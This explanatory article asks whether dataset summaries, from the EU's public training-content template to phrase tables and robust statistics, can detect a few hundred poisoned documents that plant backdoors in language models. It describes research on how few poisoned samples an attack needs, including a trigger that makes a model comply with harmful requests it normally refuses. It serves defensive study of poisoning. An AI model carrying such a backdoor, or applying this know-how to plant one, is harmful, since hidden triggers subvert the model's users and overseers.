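# Can dataset summaries detect a handful of poisoned samples and rare triggers?

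## What counts as a dataset summary, and what would it mean for one to catch poison?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting the text of an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider has a fair chance of getting a few documents into the collection. A *poisoned sample* is a training record that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns.

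The attacker often wants to create a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular *trigger* is present in the input. The trigger can be a phrase, a pattern or a circumstance. The *payload* is the behaviour it activates, as it appears in the poisoned samples. Suppose a prankster publishes pages in which the words "purple lighthouse" always lead into a passage about porridge. A model that has learned this link answers unrelated questions as well as any other model, but writes about porridge when a user mentions a purple lighthouse. The phrase is the trigger, the passage about porridge is the payload, the learned link between them is the backdoor, and each page is a poisoned sample. Ordinary testing tends to miss such a backdoor because testers have no reason to type the phrase, which is why people want to catch the pages in the training data.

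How hard that is depends on how many there are. Write *n* for the number of records in the dataset, *k* for the number of poisoned ones, and ε for the contamination fraction, *k*/*n*. Take a dataset of *n* = 100 million documents with *k* = 250 poisoned ones among them, a number that was enough to plant a backdoor in an experiment on models of several sizes. Then

ε = 250 / 100,000,000 = 0.0000025, or 0.00025%.

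That is one document in 400,000. A person who read one document a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would come across a poisoned one about every two years and three months. If the dataset grew to a billion documents and the attacker still needed only 250, the interval would be ten times as long.

A dataset of 100 million documents is too large for anyone to read in full, so people describe it instead. A *dataset summary* is any description computed from all of a dataset's records that is much smaller than the dataset. In *record-level inspection*, by contrast, a person or program reads or scores each record separately.

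Let D be a clean dataset, D′ the same dataset with 250 documents swapped for poisoned ones, and S the procedure that produces the summary. For a summary to catch the poison, S(D) and S(D′) must first differ, because a reader can't distinguish the datasets if their summaries are identical. The reader must also be able to recognise the difference as a sign of poison, usually without having seen D. This is harder because datasets differ for many innocent reasons, and a change that looks just like one of those doesn't help the reader detect poison.

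### From source lists to fingerprints

The coarsest summaries list sources and their sizes, such as the number of pages taken from a web crawl or a book archive. They show where the documents came from but almost nothing about what is in them. Our 250 documents would be too few to change a rounded total.

Averages preserve a little more information. An analyst turns each document into a set of numbers, such as its length or how often it uses certain words, and averages each number over the whole dataset. A covariance adds how two of these numbers vary together, for instance whether long documents also tend to contain more code. With 1,000 numbers per document, there are 1,000 averages and about half a million covariances, still far fewer than the 100 million documents. But a few poisoned documents barely move an average. Suppose clean documents average 1,000 words and poisoned ones 2,000.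 The poison then moves the overall average by ε × 1,000, or 0.0025 words. If document lengths typically vary by several hundred words, chance differences in which clean pages the crawler visited move the average by more than ten times as much. So S(D) and S(D′) do differ here, but the reader can't distinguish that difference from chance variation.

Phrase counts do not dilute in the same way, because each phrase has its own row. "Purple lighthouse" might have a count of three in the clean data and 253 in the poisoned data, and the other 100 million documents don't change that count. But a reader must still find that row among a very large number of others, most of them also unfamiliar. A table of single words is small, while a complete table of five-word phrases can be about as large as the text it came from, and then it hardly counts as a summary. Its makers usually drop rare phrases to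 keep it manageable, so whether a trigger stays in the table depends on the cutoff they choose.

Descriptions written by a language model are hard to place in this order because a page of prose holds far fewer facts than a phrase table but may hold facts that no table has, such as that a batch of product reviews all seem to come from one author. In practice the model often reads only a sample, which may contain no poison. If one document in 400,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 2.5% chance of including any poisoned documents. The sample would need about 277,000 documents for an even chance and about 1.2 million for a 95% chance. Even a model that reads every document could still leave the poison out of its description because it is so rare.

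Unlike the other summaries, a cryptographic fingerprint reveals none of the dataset's details. It is a short string, commonly 64 characters, that a program computes from the entire dataset. Changing a single letter anywhere in the data will, in practice, produce a different string. The fingerprint is useful only to someone who already has the fingerprint of a copy they trust.

### The European Union's template

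The best-known official dataset summary is at the coarse end of this range. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) provides the form.

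For each modality (text, images, audio or video), the provider ticks one of three size ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The notice explicitly does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources. They must name and link any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used in that modality, and may describe smaller ones in general terms. For material they scraped from the web themselves, they list the top 10% of domain names by size of scraped content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. For data licensed from rightsholders, providers need only confirm that they used it and name the modality.

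The form's contents fit its aims. The European Commission lists copyright first, followed by data protection and consumer rights, non-discrimination and cultural diversity, freedom of research, and competitive markets. It does not list security against tampering, though it does mention that academics could use the summaries to study potential risks and harms associated with the data. The Commission also had to protect trade secrets, and it deliberately left providers' methods of curating data out of the form. Its AI Office, which supervises the rules, may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check the training data work by work.

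The 250 poisoned documents are far too few to change the size range ticked on the form. At 1,000 tokens each, the 100 million documents total 100 billion tokens, which falls in the middle range. The dataset could grow or shrink almost a hundredfold and stay in that range, while the poison accounts for only 250,000 tokens.

The domain list is unlikely to reveal the poison. Suppose the developer's crawler collected all its data from a million domains and the list names the largest 10%, or 100,000. If an attacker puts one poisoned document on each of 250 small sites that the crawler already visited, all 250 sites fall below the cutoff and the list doesn't change. If the sites are new, the total rises to 1,000,250 and the list gains 25 names, but these are unpoisoned sites that were previously just below the cutoff. Poison on a big platform where users post their own text doesn't change the list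 either, because the platform is already on it. The attacker would have to put all 250 documents on one site to have much chance of getting it listed, and the reader would then see one more unfamiliar name among 100,000, with no indication of what is on its pages.

The domain list may also well not cover the documents at all, because it applies only to pages the provider crawled or had others crawl on its behalf. Pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web that many developers use, count as a public dataset, so the provider reports the dataset's name but not its domains. Even for pages the list does cover, the rule was unclear at first. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that nobody could tell whether the 10% applied to each modality or to everything together.

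As of early December 2026, publishing the form is legally required, and the grace period for new models has ended. According to the European Commission, the duty to publish began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, but models that were on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027. Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That week the Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published the training-data form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de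 sécurité*.

Providers have published less than the form requires. In January, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries after an exhaustive search. Two of these researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has kept counting. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) noted that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. By the start of December, the running tally in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one.

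One gap the AI Accountability Lab found is that most providers mentioned Common Crawl but did not give the version. The archive comes in dated versions, each with different pages. For security, the version may be more useful than everything else on the form, though the form's drafters probably did not have poisoning in mind. An outsider who knew the version could download the same pages and search them one by one. They would not know which pages the developer had filtered out, but they would be inspecting individual records in something close to the real data.

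California has a similar law, in force since 1 January 2026, which requires a "high-level summary" across twelve categories. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early results vague, and OpenAI's disclosure does little more than name broad types of source, such as public internet data, licensed datasets and synthetic data. Orr doubts that finer detail alone would bring accountability, because a list of contents does not explain why a company chose them. Finer detail would not do much against poison either. If a provider published every domain with its number of documents, the poisoned sites would appear as 250 rows with a count of one, probably among many thousands of other rows with the same count.

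### Telling, finding and limiting the harm

"Detecting" poison can mean quite different things, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

The least ambitious task is *telling* whether a dataset contains poison. The test gives one yes-or-no answer for the whole dataset, and a good test rarely flags a clean dataset or misses a poisoned one. An outsider who sees only a published summary can hope for no more than this. A fingerprint that doesn't match a trusted copy's helps, because it proves that the dataset has changed. It doesn't prove malice, since correcting a typo would also change the fingerprint, and it doesn't show where in the 100 million documents the change is.

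*Finding* the poisoned records means identifying the 250. A developer can attempt this because they have the documents, and a summary can narrow the search. If a row in a phrase table looks suspicious, the developer can look up the documents that contain the phrase. The difficulty is that poisoned documents are so rare. A filter that flagged every poisoned document and only 1% of the clean ones would still flag about a million documents, of which one in 4,000 would be poisoned, and someone would have to check them.

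*Limiting the harm* means making sure that the finished model does not produce porridge, whether or not anyone ever learns about the lighthouse. The filter that did poorly earlier works very well for this. The developer can delete everything it flags without reading it, lose 1% of the data, and train on a clean dataset without ever learning that it had been poisoned. A worse filter that misses a tenth of the poison would leave 25 poisoned documents behind, and whether that is good enough depends on how many the attack needs. Other defences leave the data alone and change the training, or the model afterwards. Telling does not limit the harm by itself, because a developer who learns only that there is poison somewhere in the 100 million documents still has to throw them all out or start looking for it.

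## How many poisoned samples does an attack need as the dataset grows?

The figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment which found that, at least for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents an attack needs does not grow in proportion to the dataset. Researchers used to measure an attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, often a fixed figure such as 0.1%. That share is 100,000 documents in a dataset of 100 million, and a million in a dataset ten times as large. If attacks needed a fixed share, large models would be safer than small ones, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to write more poisoned documents.

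### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination with three different random seeds.

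The payload was a run of random tokens. The researchers measured its effect with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

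The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack still worked even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20.

However, 250 was simply the only number between 100 and 500 that the researchers tried, so it has no special status. Curves published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, show that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed about 150 to 250. The smallest model also ended up with the weakest backdoor, so the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison.

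Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in these experiments. Larger models learn more from each example, which could hide a real effect of dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual data change the dataset size while keeping the model size fixed. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is good evidence against a hidden dilution effect, but it covers only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

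Our example dataset of 100 billion tokens is well within the range that Souly and colleagues tested, but the top size category on the EU's form starts at 10 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times the largest dataset in their experiment.

### Other behaviours, other stages of training

To test whether the result applied only to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training the open 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a copy saved halfway through its original training, and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on so far, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

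The arrangement of the poisoned samples did matter. Models train in batches, which are groups of samples processed together before each adjustment of the model's parameters. When the researchers put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments to form, so putting many poisoned samples in one batch partly wastes them. In the most extreme case, the backdoor took hold after four batches made entirely of poisoned samples, or about 4,000 samples. The result was the same whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text.

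The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later and much shorter round of training on selected examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests it normally refuses. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples needed. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to pass 80% success with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. Lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

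For the Llama runs, they searched for a formula that would predict the success rate from *n* and *k*, and arrived at

success ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*k*).

The success rate stays the same as long as 0.86^*k* times the logarithm of *n* stays the same. Squaring the dataset size, say from a thousand samples to a million, doubles the logarithm, and an attacker can offset that with about five more poisoned samples, which halve 0.86^*k*. The formula shouldn't be taken too literally, since the data only go up to 100,000 samples and the researchers warn that quite different formulas could fit about as well. But it does show that the number of poisoned samples needed barely rises as the dataset grows. The researchers' formula for the Pythia runs does not contain *n* at all.

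### Where 250 is not enough

Producing gibberish is one of the easier behaviors to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker's pages would first have to get through a crawler and several filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to place text in public comments would end up in a dataset filtered with one openly available set of tools. At that rate, 250 surviving documents would take about 190,000 attempts. The paper also reports that having a language model rewrite the documents before training removes gibberish poison, but about two thirds of false claims survive.

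Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, matters even more. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In fine-tuning, the backdoor almost disappeared when all the poison came first and 100,000 clean samples followed. They also imitated safety training on a small scale, using German questions answered in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But those examples trained directly against the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't count on doing that.

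A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put them through three stages of clean post-training, which turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The payload was a harmful command, and they counted an attack as successful on a request if the agent produced that command at least once in 32 tries. When poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, the attack's success rate against the largest model was 92.7% with a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request and 10.5% with an artificial one.

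At 0.1%, however, the poison amounted to roughly 500,000 short documents. With fewer documents, the attack mostly failed. The table gives the highest success rate that Hu and colleagues found with any trigger, after all post-training, for each number of documents. Each figure comes from a single training run.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
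| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The dataset in the bottom row is about the size of our example dataset, and the attack failed there with 250 documents. This could be partly because the documents were short, about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the earlier study. But length can't be the whole explanation, because 2,500 of these documents contain more text in total than the earlier study's 250, and the attack still worked on at most 1.4% of requests.

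The results show that this behaviour takes far more poison than producing gibberish does. They don't refute the constant count, because the experiment doesn't really test it. In the runs at 0.1%, every model trained on a dataset of the same size, so a fixed share was also a fixed count. In the runs with fewer documents, the model and the dataset grew together, and the last column of the table rises and falls with no visible trend.

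Graf and colleagues provide a better comparison, although they studied a slightly different attack, one with no trigger. Their poison praised one company over a competitor, and they measured how far a model's preference moved. They set the poison as a share of the tokens, so larger models, which trained on more text, also got more poison. At 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters to 11.2 points in one with 1.3 billion.

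Their figures also let us compare models that got nearly the same amount of poison at very different shares. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference moved by 9.5 points. A 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on about 284,000, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. The effect was almost the same despite the tenfold difference in share. A second pair fits less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved a 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2. In both pairs, the amount of poison predicts the effect much better than the share does. Most of the effect faded after instruction training, and no more than 3.3 points remained in the two largest models.

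The number of poisoned samples an attack needs can vary widely even within one task. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), some versions of an attack on a model that judges the mood of tweets succeeded at least 99% of the time with 100 poisoned samples, while others succeeded less than 8% of the time with 200.

So 250 documents is a reasonable figure for a simple backdoor in a model that has not yet gone through post-training, and so few are hard to find. An attack that needs 50,000 documents would be far easier to notice. In a dataset of 100 million, that is one document in 2,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five.

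### Why a count can matter more than a share

Suppose a simple program predicts the next words by looking up what followed the same phrase in its training data. Of the 253 passages that contain "purple lighthouse", three are clean and 250 continue with porridge, so the program predicts porridge after that phrase with about 99% probability.

The size of the dataset does not enter into this calculation. The other 100 million documents are about other things and contain no evidence about what follows a purple lighthouse. If *c* is the number of clean documents that contain the trigger, the share that matters is

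*k* / (*k* + *c*),

and not *k*/*n*. When the dataset grows tenfold, *c* might grow from three to 30, and the probability of porridge falls only to 89%. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, it stays at 100% however large the dataset gets. A common trigger is a different matter. If the attacker chose the word "lighthouse" alone, and 30,000 clean documents contained it, the poison would make up less than 1% of its occurrences.

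A neural network stores everything it learns in the same parameters, so training on unrelated text can gradually erase a backdoor, as the Pythia experiments showed. But this happens surprisingly slowly. In Souly and colleagues' experiment with 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model's training data contained about one poisoned document per 48 million tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model's data contained about one per billion tokens, and that model still learned the backdoor. It forgot less between poisoned documents than it learned from the next one, perhaps partly because larger models learn more from each document.

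*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which both situations occur. The learner estimates many separate quantities, and each training example affects only one of these estimates. If every quantity has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison, and the extra error it causes is proportional to (ετ)², where τ caps the influence of a single example. If each quantity has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example outweighs them. Then ε determines how many of the estimates go wrong but not how wrong they are, and the extra error is proportional to ετ².

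Ignoring constants, the second error is larger by a factor of 1/ε, which is 400,000 in our example. Their model has no triggers, but a rare trigger closely resembles a quantity with few clean examples. The rule has exceptions for the same reason. More clean data should help when they are relevant to the behaviour an attacker wants to change, and the success of some attacks does depend on the percentage of poisoned samples.

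### A single poisoned sample

For some simple kinds of model, an attack needs only one poisoned sample. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, without assuming that the attacker has seen any of the clean training records.

Their first result concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the input by a weight, add up the results and choose between two classes according to whether the sum is positive. The attacker must know the size of the training set, the training method and its settings, an upper limit on the size of the clean inputs and a limit on the model's outputs. Under these assumptions, one poisoned sample is enough, with high probability, to make the trained classifier assign every clean input to the attacker's chosen class once the trigger is added. For linear models that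 predict a number instead of a class, the attacker must also be able to query the finished model.

The result for neural networks requires more assumptions. It covers ReLU networks, in which each layer except the last replaces negative values with zero. The layers have to be very wide, the weights have to stay close to their random starting values during training, and the prediction errors have to stay within a known limit. The attacker also needs to know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poisoned sample.

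In the general bound for linear models, the values in the single poisoned sample must grow at least in proportion to the dataset size *n*. With 100 million records, the sample could be so large that anyone who looked at the dataset's largest values would notice it. Averaging wouldn't hide it either, because a record that grows as fast as the dataset still shifts the average by a fixed amount. Peinemann and colleagues don't claim that their attack is hard to detect, and leave that question to others. On standard test datasets, however, their attack had a perfect success rate using samples with much smaller values than the worst case requires.

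The attack needs far fewer poisoned samples if the clean data never vary in some direction, for instance if one pixel is black in every image. If the attacker knows of such a direction, the number of poisoned samples no longer has to grow with the dataset size *n*. This is an extreme case of the purple lighthouse example, because no clean record has anything to do with the trigger. For linear models, the paper proves that the poisoned and clean models then give identical answers on all clean inputs.

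The theorem rules out any general law that the number of poisoned samples must rise with the size of the dataset. This doesn't mean that one web page can plant a backdoor in a chatbot, because a document is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can't multiply it by a million.

### Does the finished model look worse?

A developer with too much data to read probably can't detect the poison from the trained model's results on ordinary tests either. Souly and colleagues gave a Pythia model five batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, about 5,000 in total, and compared it with the clean original on a range of standard tests. The largest difference was on a test of logical reasoning, where accuracy fell from 23.0% to 22.0%. That drop is smaller than the 1.5-point gap between the clean model's 23.0% and its published score of 21.5% on the same test.

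Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. After the first round of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The finished agents never produced the harmful command in an ordinary test of command-line tasks.

There is a theoretical reason to expect so little damage. Imagine that a model has a single parameter θ, that the best value for clean data is 0, and that the error on clean data is ½*h*θ², where *h* says how steeply the error rises. A fraction ε of poison pulls the parameter with a force ε*g*. It settles roughly where the two balance, at a distance of ε*g*/*h* from the best value. The error on clean data is then

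½*h* · (ε*g*/*h*)² = ε²*g*²/(2*h*).

When a model is at a smooth minimum of its error, a small shift in its parameters raises the error in proportion to the square of the shift. Halving the poison halves the shift, which cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds in general for models with many parameters, as long as the error varies smoothly and the clean model sits at a proper minimum.

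Real language models did not follow this rule. The same researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with varying amounts of gibberish or language-switching poison, and compared each with an unpoisoned model of the same design and amount of training. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was close to a power law, *C*ε^*a*, but the exponent *a* was generally not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. They suspect the cause is rare, highly informative examples that a model has not fully learned when training stops, but they have not proved the assumptions needed to apply this explanation to real language models.

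This power law can't be relied on to predict the damage from 250 documents, where ε = 0.0000025. Halder and colleagues used more poison than studies of backdoors do, because they wanted to measure a general decline in quality, and they say that the law need not hold for very small ε. The prediction would also depend heavily on the exponent. With *a* = 2, ε^*a* is about 0.000000000006. With *a* = 1 it is 0.0000025, and with *a* = ½ it is 0.0016, more than 200 million times the first figure. Even the last would be hard to use in practice, because the experiment compared each poisoned model with a clean twin. A developer would need a clean copy of the dataset to train that twin, and anyone who had one would not need to look for poison.

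## What do contamination models and breakdown points say about so few bad records?

Statisticians were studying small numbers of bad records decades before anyone trained a language model on the web. Their field, robust statistics, is mostly about keeping bad records from spoiling an estimate rather than finding them. But its results also show how far a few records can move a summary, and 250 documents in 100 million can usually hardly move it.

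### Huber's contamination model

The standard model dates from 1964, when the statistician Peter Huber published *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted in 1992). It assumes that the data come from the mixture

(1−ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of clean records and Q can be anything at all. Imagine tossing a heavily biased coin for each record. With probability 1−ε the record comes from P, and with probability ε it comes from Q, but nobody who analyses the data sees the coin. With ε = 0.0000025 and 100 million tosses, the number of records from Q averages 250 and usually lies between 220 and 280.

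The model is used to estimate some feature of P, such as its mean, as accurately as possible whatever Q is. Huber assumed P was a normal distribution (the bell curve) and found that the best estimators lie between the mean and the median.

Data poisoning fits Huber's model imperfectly, because an attacker writes the 250 documents as a set rather than drawing them independently. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two stronger attackers. An oblivious attacker can coordinate the bad records but must choose them before seeing the clean ones, much like someone who publishes web pages and waits for a crawler. An adaptive attacker sees the whole clean dataset first. The difference between these models hardly affects how many records a statistician needs to estimate a mean, so Huber's simpler model is good enough here.

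Under this model, nobody can estimate the contamination fraction ε without assuming something about Q, as Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) point out in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*. Q can be any distribution, so part of it may look exactly like P. A dataset with 250 strange documents fits a contamination fraction of 0.00025%, but it fits 1% equally well if the other 999,750 documents from Q look clean.

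### How much damage 250 records can do to a mean

Suppose an analyst describes each document by *p* numbers and wants to know the *p* clean means. To keep the mathematics simple, let each number follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that the smallest squared error anyone can guarantee against every possible Q is of order

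max(*p*/*n*, ε²).

"Of order" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on *p*, *n* or ε.

The term *p*/*n* is ordinary sampling noise, which would be present even without bad records. The average of *n* clean values has an expected squared error of 1/*n*, and summing over the *p* averages gives *p*/*n*.

The ε² term is the error that comes from not knowing which records are bad. Two bell curves whose centres are a small distance δ apart overlap except for a share of about 0.4δ of each. If that share is no larger than about ε, an attacker can make the two contaminated distributions identical by adding to each curve the part that only the other has. No amount of data can then show which centre is the true one, so every estimator must be wrong by at least δ/2 in one of the two cases. This works for δ up to about 2.5ε, so a squared error of order ε² is unavoidable.

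Now put in ε = *k*/*n*. Contamination matters less than sampling noise when *k*²/*n*² is smaller than *p*/*n*, or

*k* < √(*pn*).

With *p* = 1,000 and *n* = 100 million, the sampling error is about 0.0032. The error from 250 bad records is about 0.0000025, more than 1,200 times smaller. It would take about √(*pn*), or 316,000, bad records to match the sampling error. So 250 poisoned documents are too few to noticeably shift a good robust mean, which means the mean can't be used to detect them.

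A fixed number of bad records is harder to detect in a larger dataset. The table shows this for a single number per document (*p* = 1), ignoring constant factors.

| Records | Sampling noise, 1/√*n* | Effect of 250 bad records, *k*/*n* | Noise divided by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,500 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 4 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0000025 | 40 |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 0.000000025 | 400 |

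The figure of 316,000 assumes the best possible estimator. Chen and colleagues reached the optimal rate with Tukey's median, which extends the median to many dimensions but is impractical to compute when *p* is large. Taking the median of each of the *p* numbers separately is easy, but then bad records start to matter at about √*n*, or 10,000. *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (Dalalyan and Minasyan, 2020) gives a near-optimal estimator that can be computed in reasonable time. Its guarantee replaces ε with ε√log(1/ε), which is only 3.6 times as large in our example. An attacker's 250 documents are far below the threshold for all of these methods.

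### Breakdown points

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest fraction of bad records that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. According to Davies and Gather (2005), Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Huber later gave the simpler finite-sample version that most people now use.

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, compare the mean and median of five measurements of a length: 6.25, 6.27, 6.28, 6.31 and 6.34. The mean is 6.29 and the median is 6.28. If someone misplaces a decimal point and writes 63.1 for 6.31, the mean rises to 17.65 but the median is still 6.28. If they write 63,100, the mean rises above 12,000 and the median doesn't change.

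One bad record can move the mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/*n*. Moving the median without limit takes three of the five records, or about half the records in a large dataset. No sensible estimator has a breakdown point above one half, because if most records are bad, nothing in the data shows which group is clean. In our example, an attacker needs one record to break the mean and about 50 million to break the median.

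However, the breakdown point concerns only unlimited movement in an estimate, and an attacker may care about a small shift. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, study how many records someone must change to move an estimate by a set amount, and how far a given number of changed records can move it.

Suppose document lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 words. Replacing 250 short documents with enormous ones moves the median by 250 places in the sorted list of 100 million. About 80,000 documents share each word count near the middle of that list, so the median will most likely stay the same. Huber's estimator limits the pull of records far from the centre. With the estimator's usual settings, Ke and Avella Medina's formula gives a maximum shift of about 0.004 words, while chance alone moves the estimate by about 0.05 words.

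### The conflict between robustness and sensitivity

This stability is useful when a summary is meant to give the typical length of a document, but it is a defect when looking for poison, because the clean and poisoned datasets have practically the same summaries.

The conflict is clearest in a yes-or-no test. Ke and Avella Medina also study the breakdown point of a test, which is the smallest fraction of records that can reverse its result. A good poison detector needs a very low breakdown point, since 250 documents in 100 million must be able to change the result from "clean" to "poisoned". But 250 harmless, unusual documents, such as a batch of garbled files, may then change it too.

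The classical test for deciding between two known distributions has the same problem. It calculates how much more likely each record is under one distribution than under the other, then multiplies these ratios together. No test is more powerful on clean data, but a single bad record with an enormous ratio can outweigh all the others. Huber capped the ratios, which limits the harm a bad record can do but also makes its effect on the result harder to notice.

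The mean has no such cap and responds to every record, but 250 records have to be extreme before their effect stands out from chance. Chance typically moves the mean of 100 million values by 0.0001 standard deviations. If 250 records each lie *d* standard deviations above the average, they move it by 0.0000025*d*, which matches the typical chance movement when *d* = 40. If document length has a standard deviation of 500 words, each poisoned document would have to be 20,000 words longer than average to match a typical chance fluctuation, and 60,000 words longer to reach three times that. A developer could find documents that long by sorting the dataset by length, without using the mean.

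Bad records can also have a large effect together without standing out individually. Dalalyan and Minasyan describe bad records that are as far from the centre as the clean ones but all in the same direction, so a filter based on distance would not catch them. With 1,000 numbers per document, a typical clean record is about 32 standard deviations from the centre, because many small deviations add up. In a dataset of 100 million records, if 1% were bad in this way, they would shift the mean by 0.32 standard deviations, about 100 times the sampling noise, but 250 bad records would shift it by only 0.00008, a fortieth of the noise. Covariance methods test for this alignment directly.

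Whether a document is extreme depends on what the analyst measures. Suppose the analyst gives each document a 1 if it contains "purple lighthouse" and a 0 otherwise. With three such documents in the clean data, the standard deviation is about 0.00017, so a poisoned document is more than 5,700 standard deviations from the average, even if its length and vocabulary are ordinary. Including the poisoned documents raises the average from 0.00000003 to 0.0000025, far more than chance would explain. Averages can therefore reveal a few records if the measured quantity hardly varies among clean documents, but someone has to think of measuring it.

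The statistical query model formalizes this situation (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, *High-Dimensional Statistics*, 2026). An algorithm in this model has no access to individual records. It can only query the average of a quantity it chooses, and the result contains an error about as large as chance variation. Researchers count how many queries the algorithm needs. An investigator who knows the trigger needs only one, but without that knowledge may have to try a very large number of phrases. Limits proved in this model do not apply to every method. Maleki and colleagues describe a problem that known fast algorithms solve with far fewer records than any practical algorithm in the model would need.

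### Why a high breakdown point does not stop a backdoor

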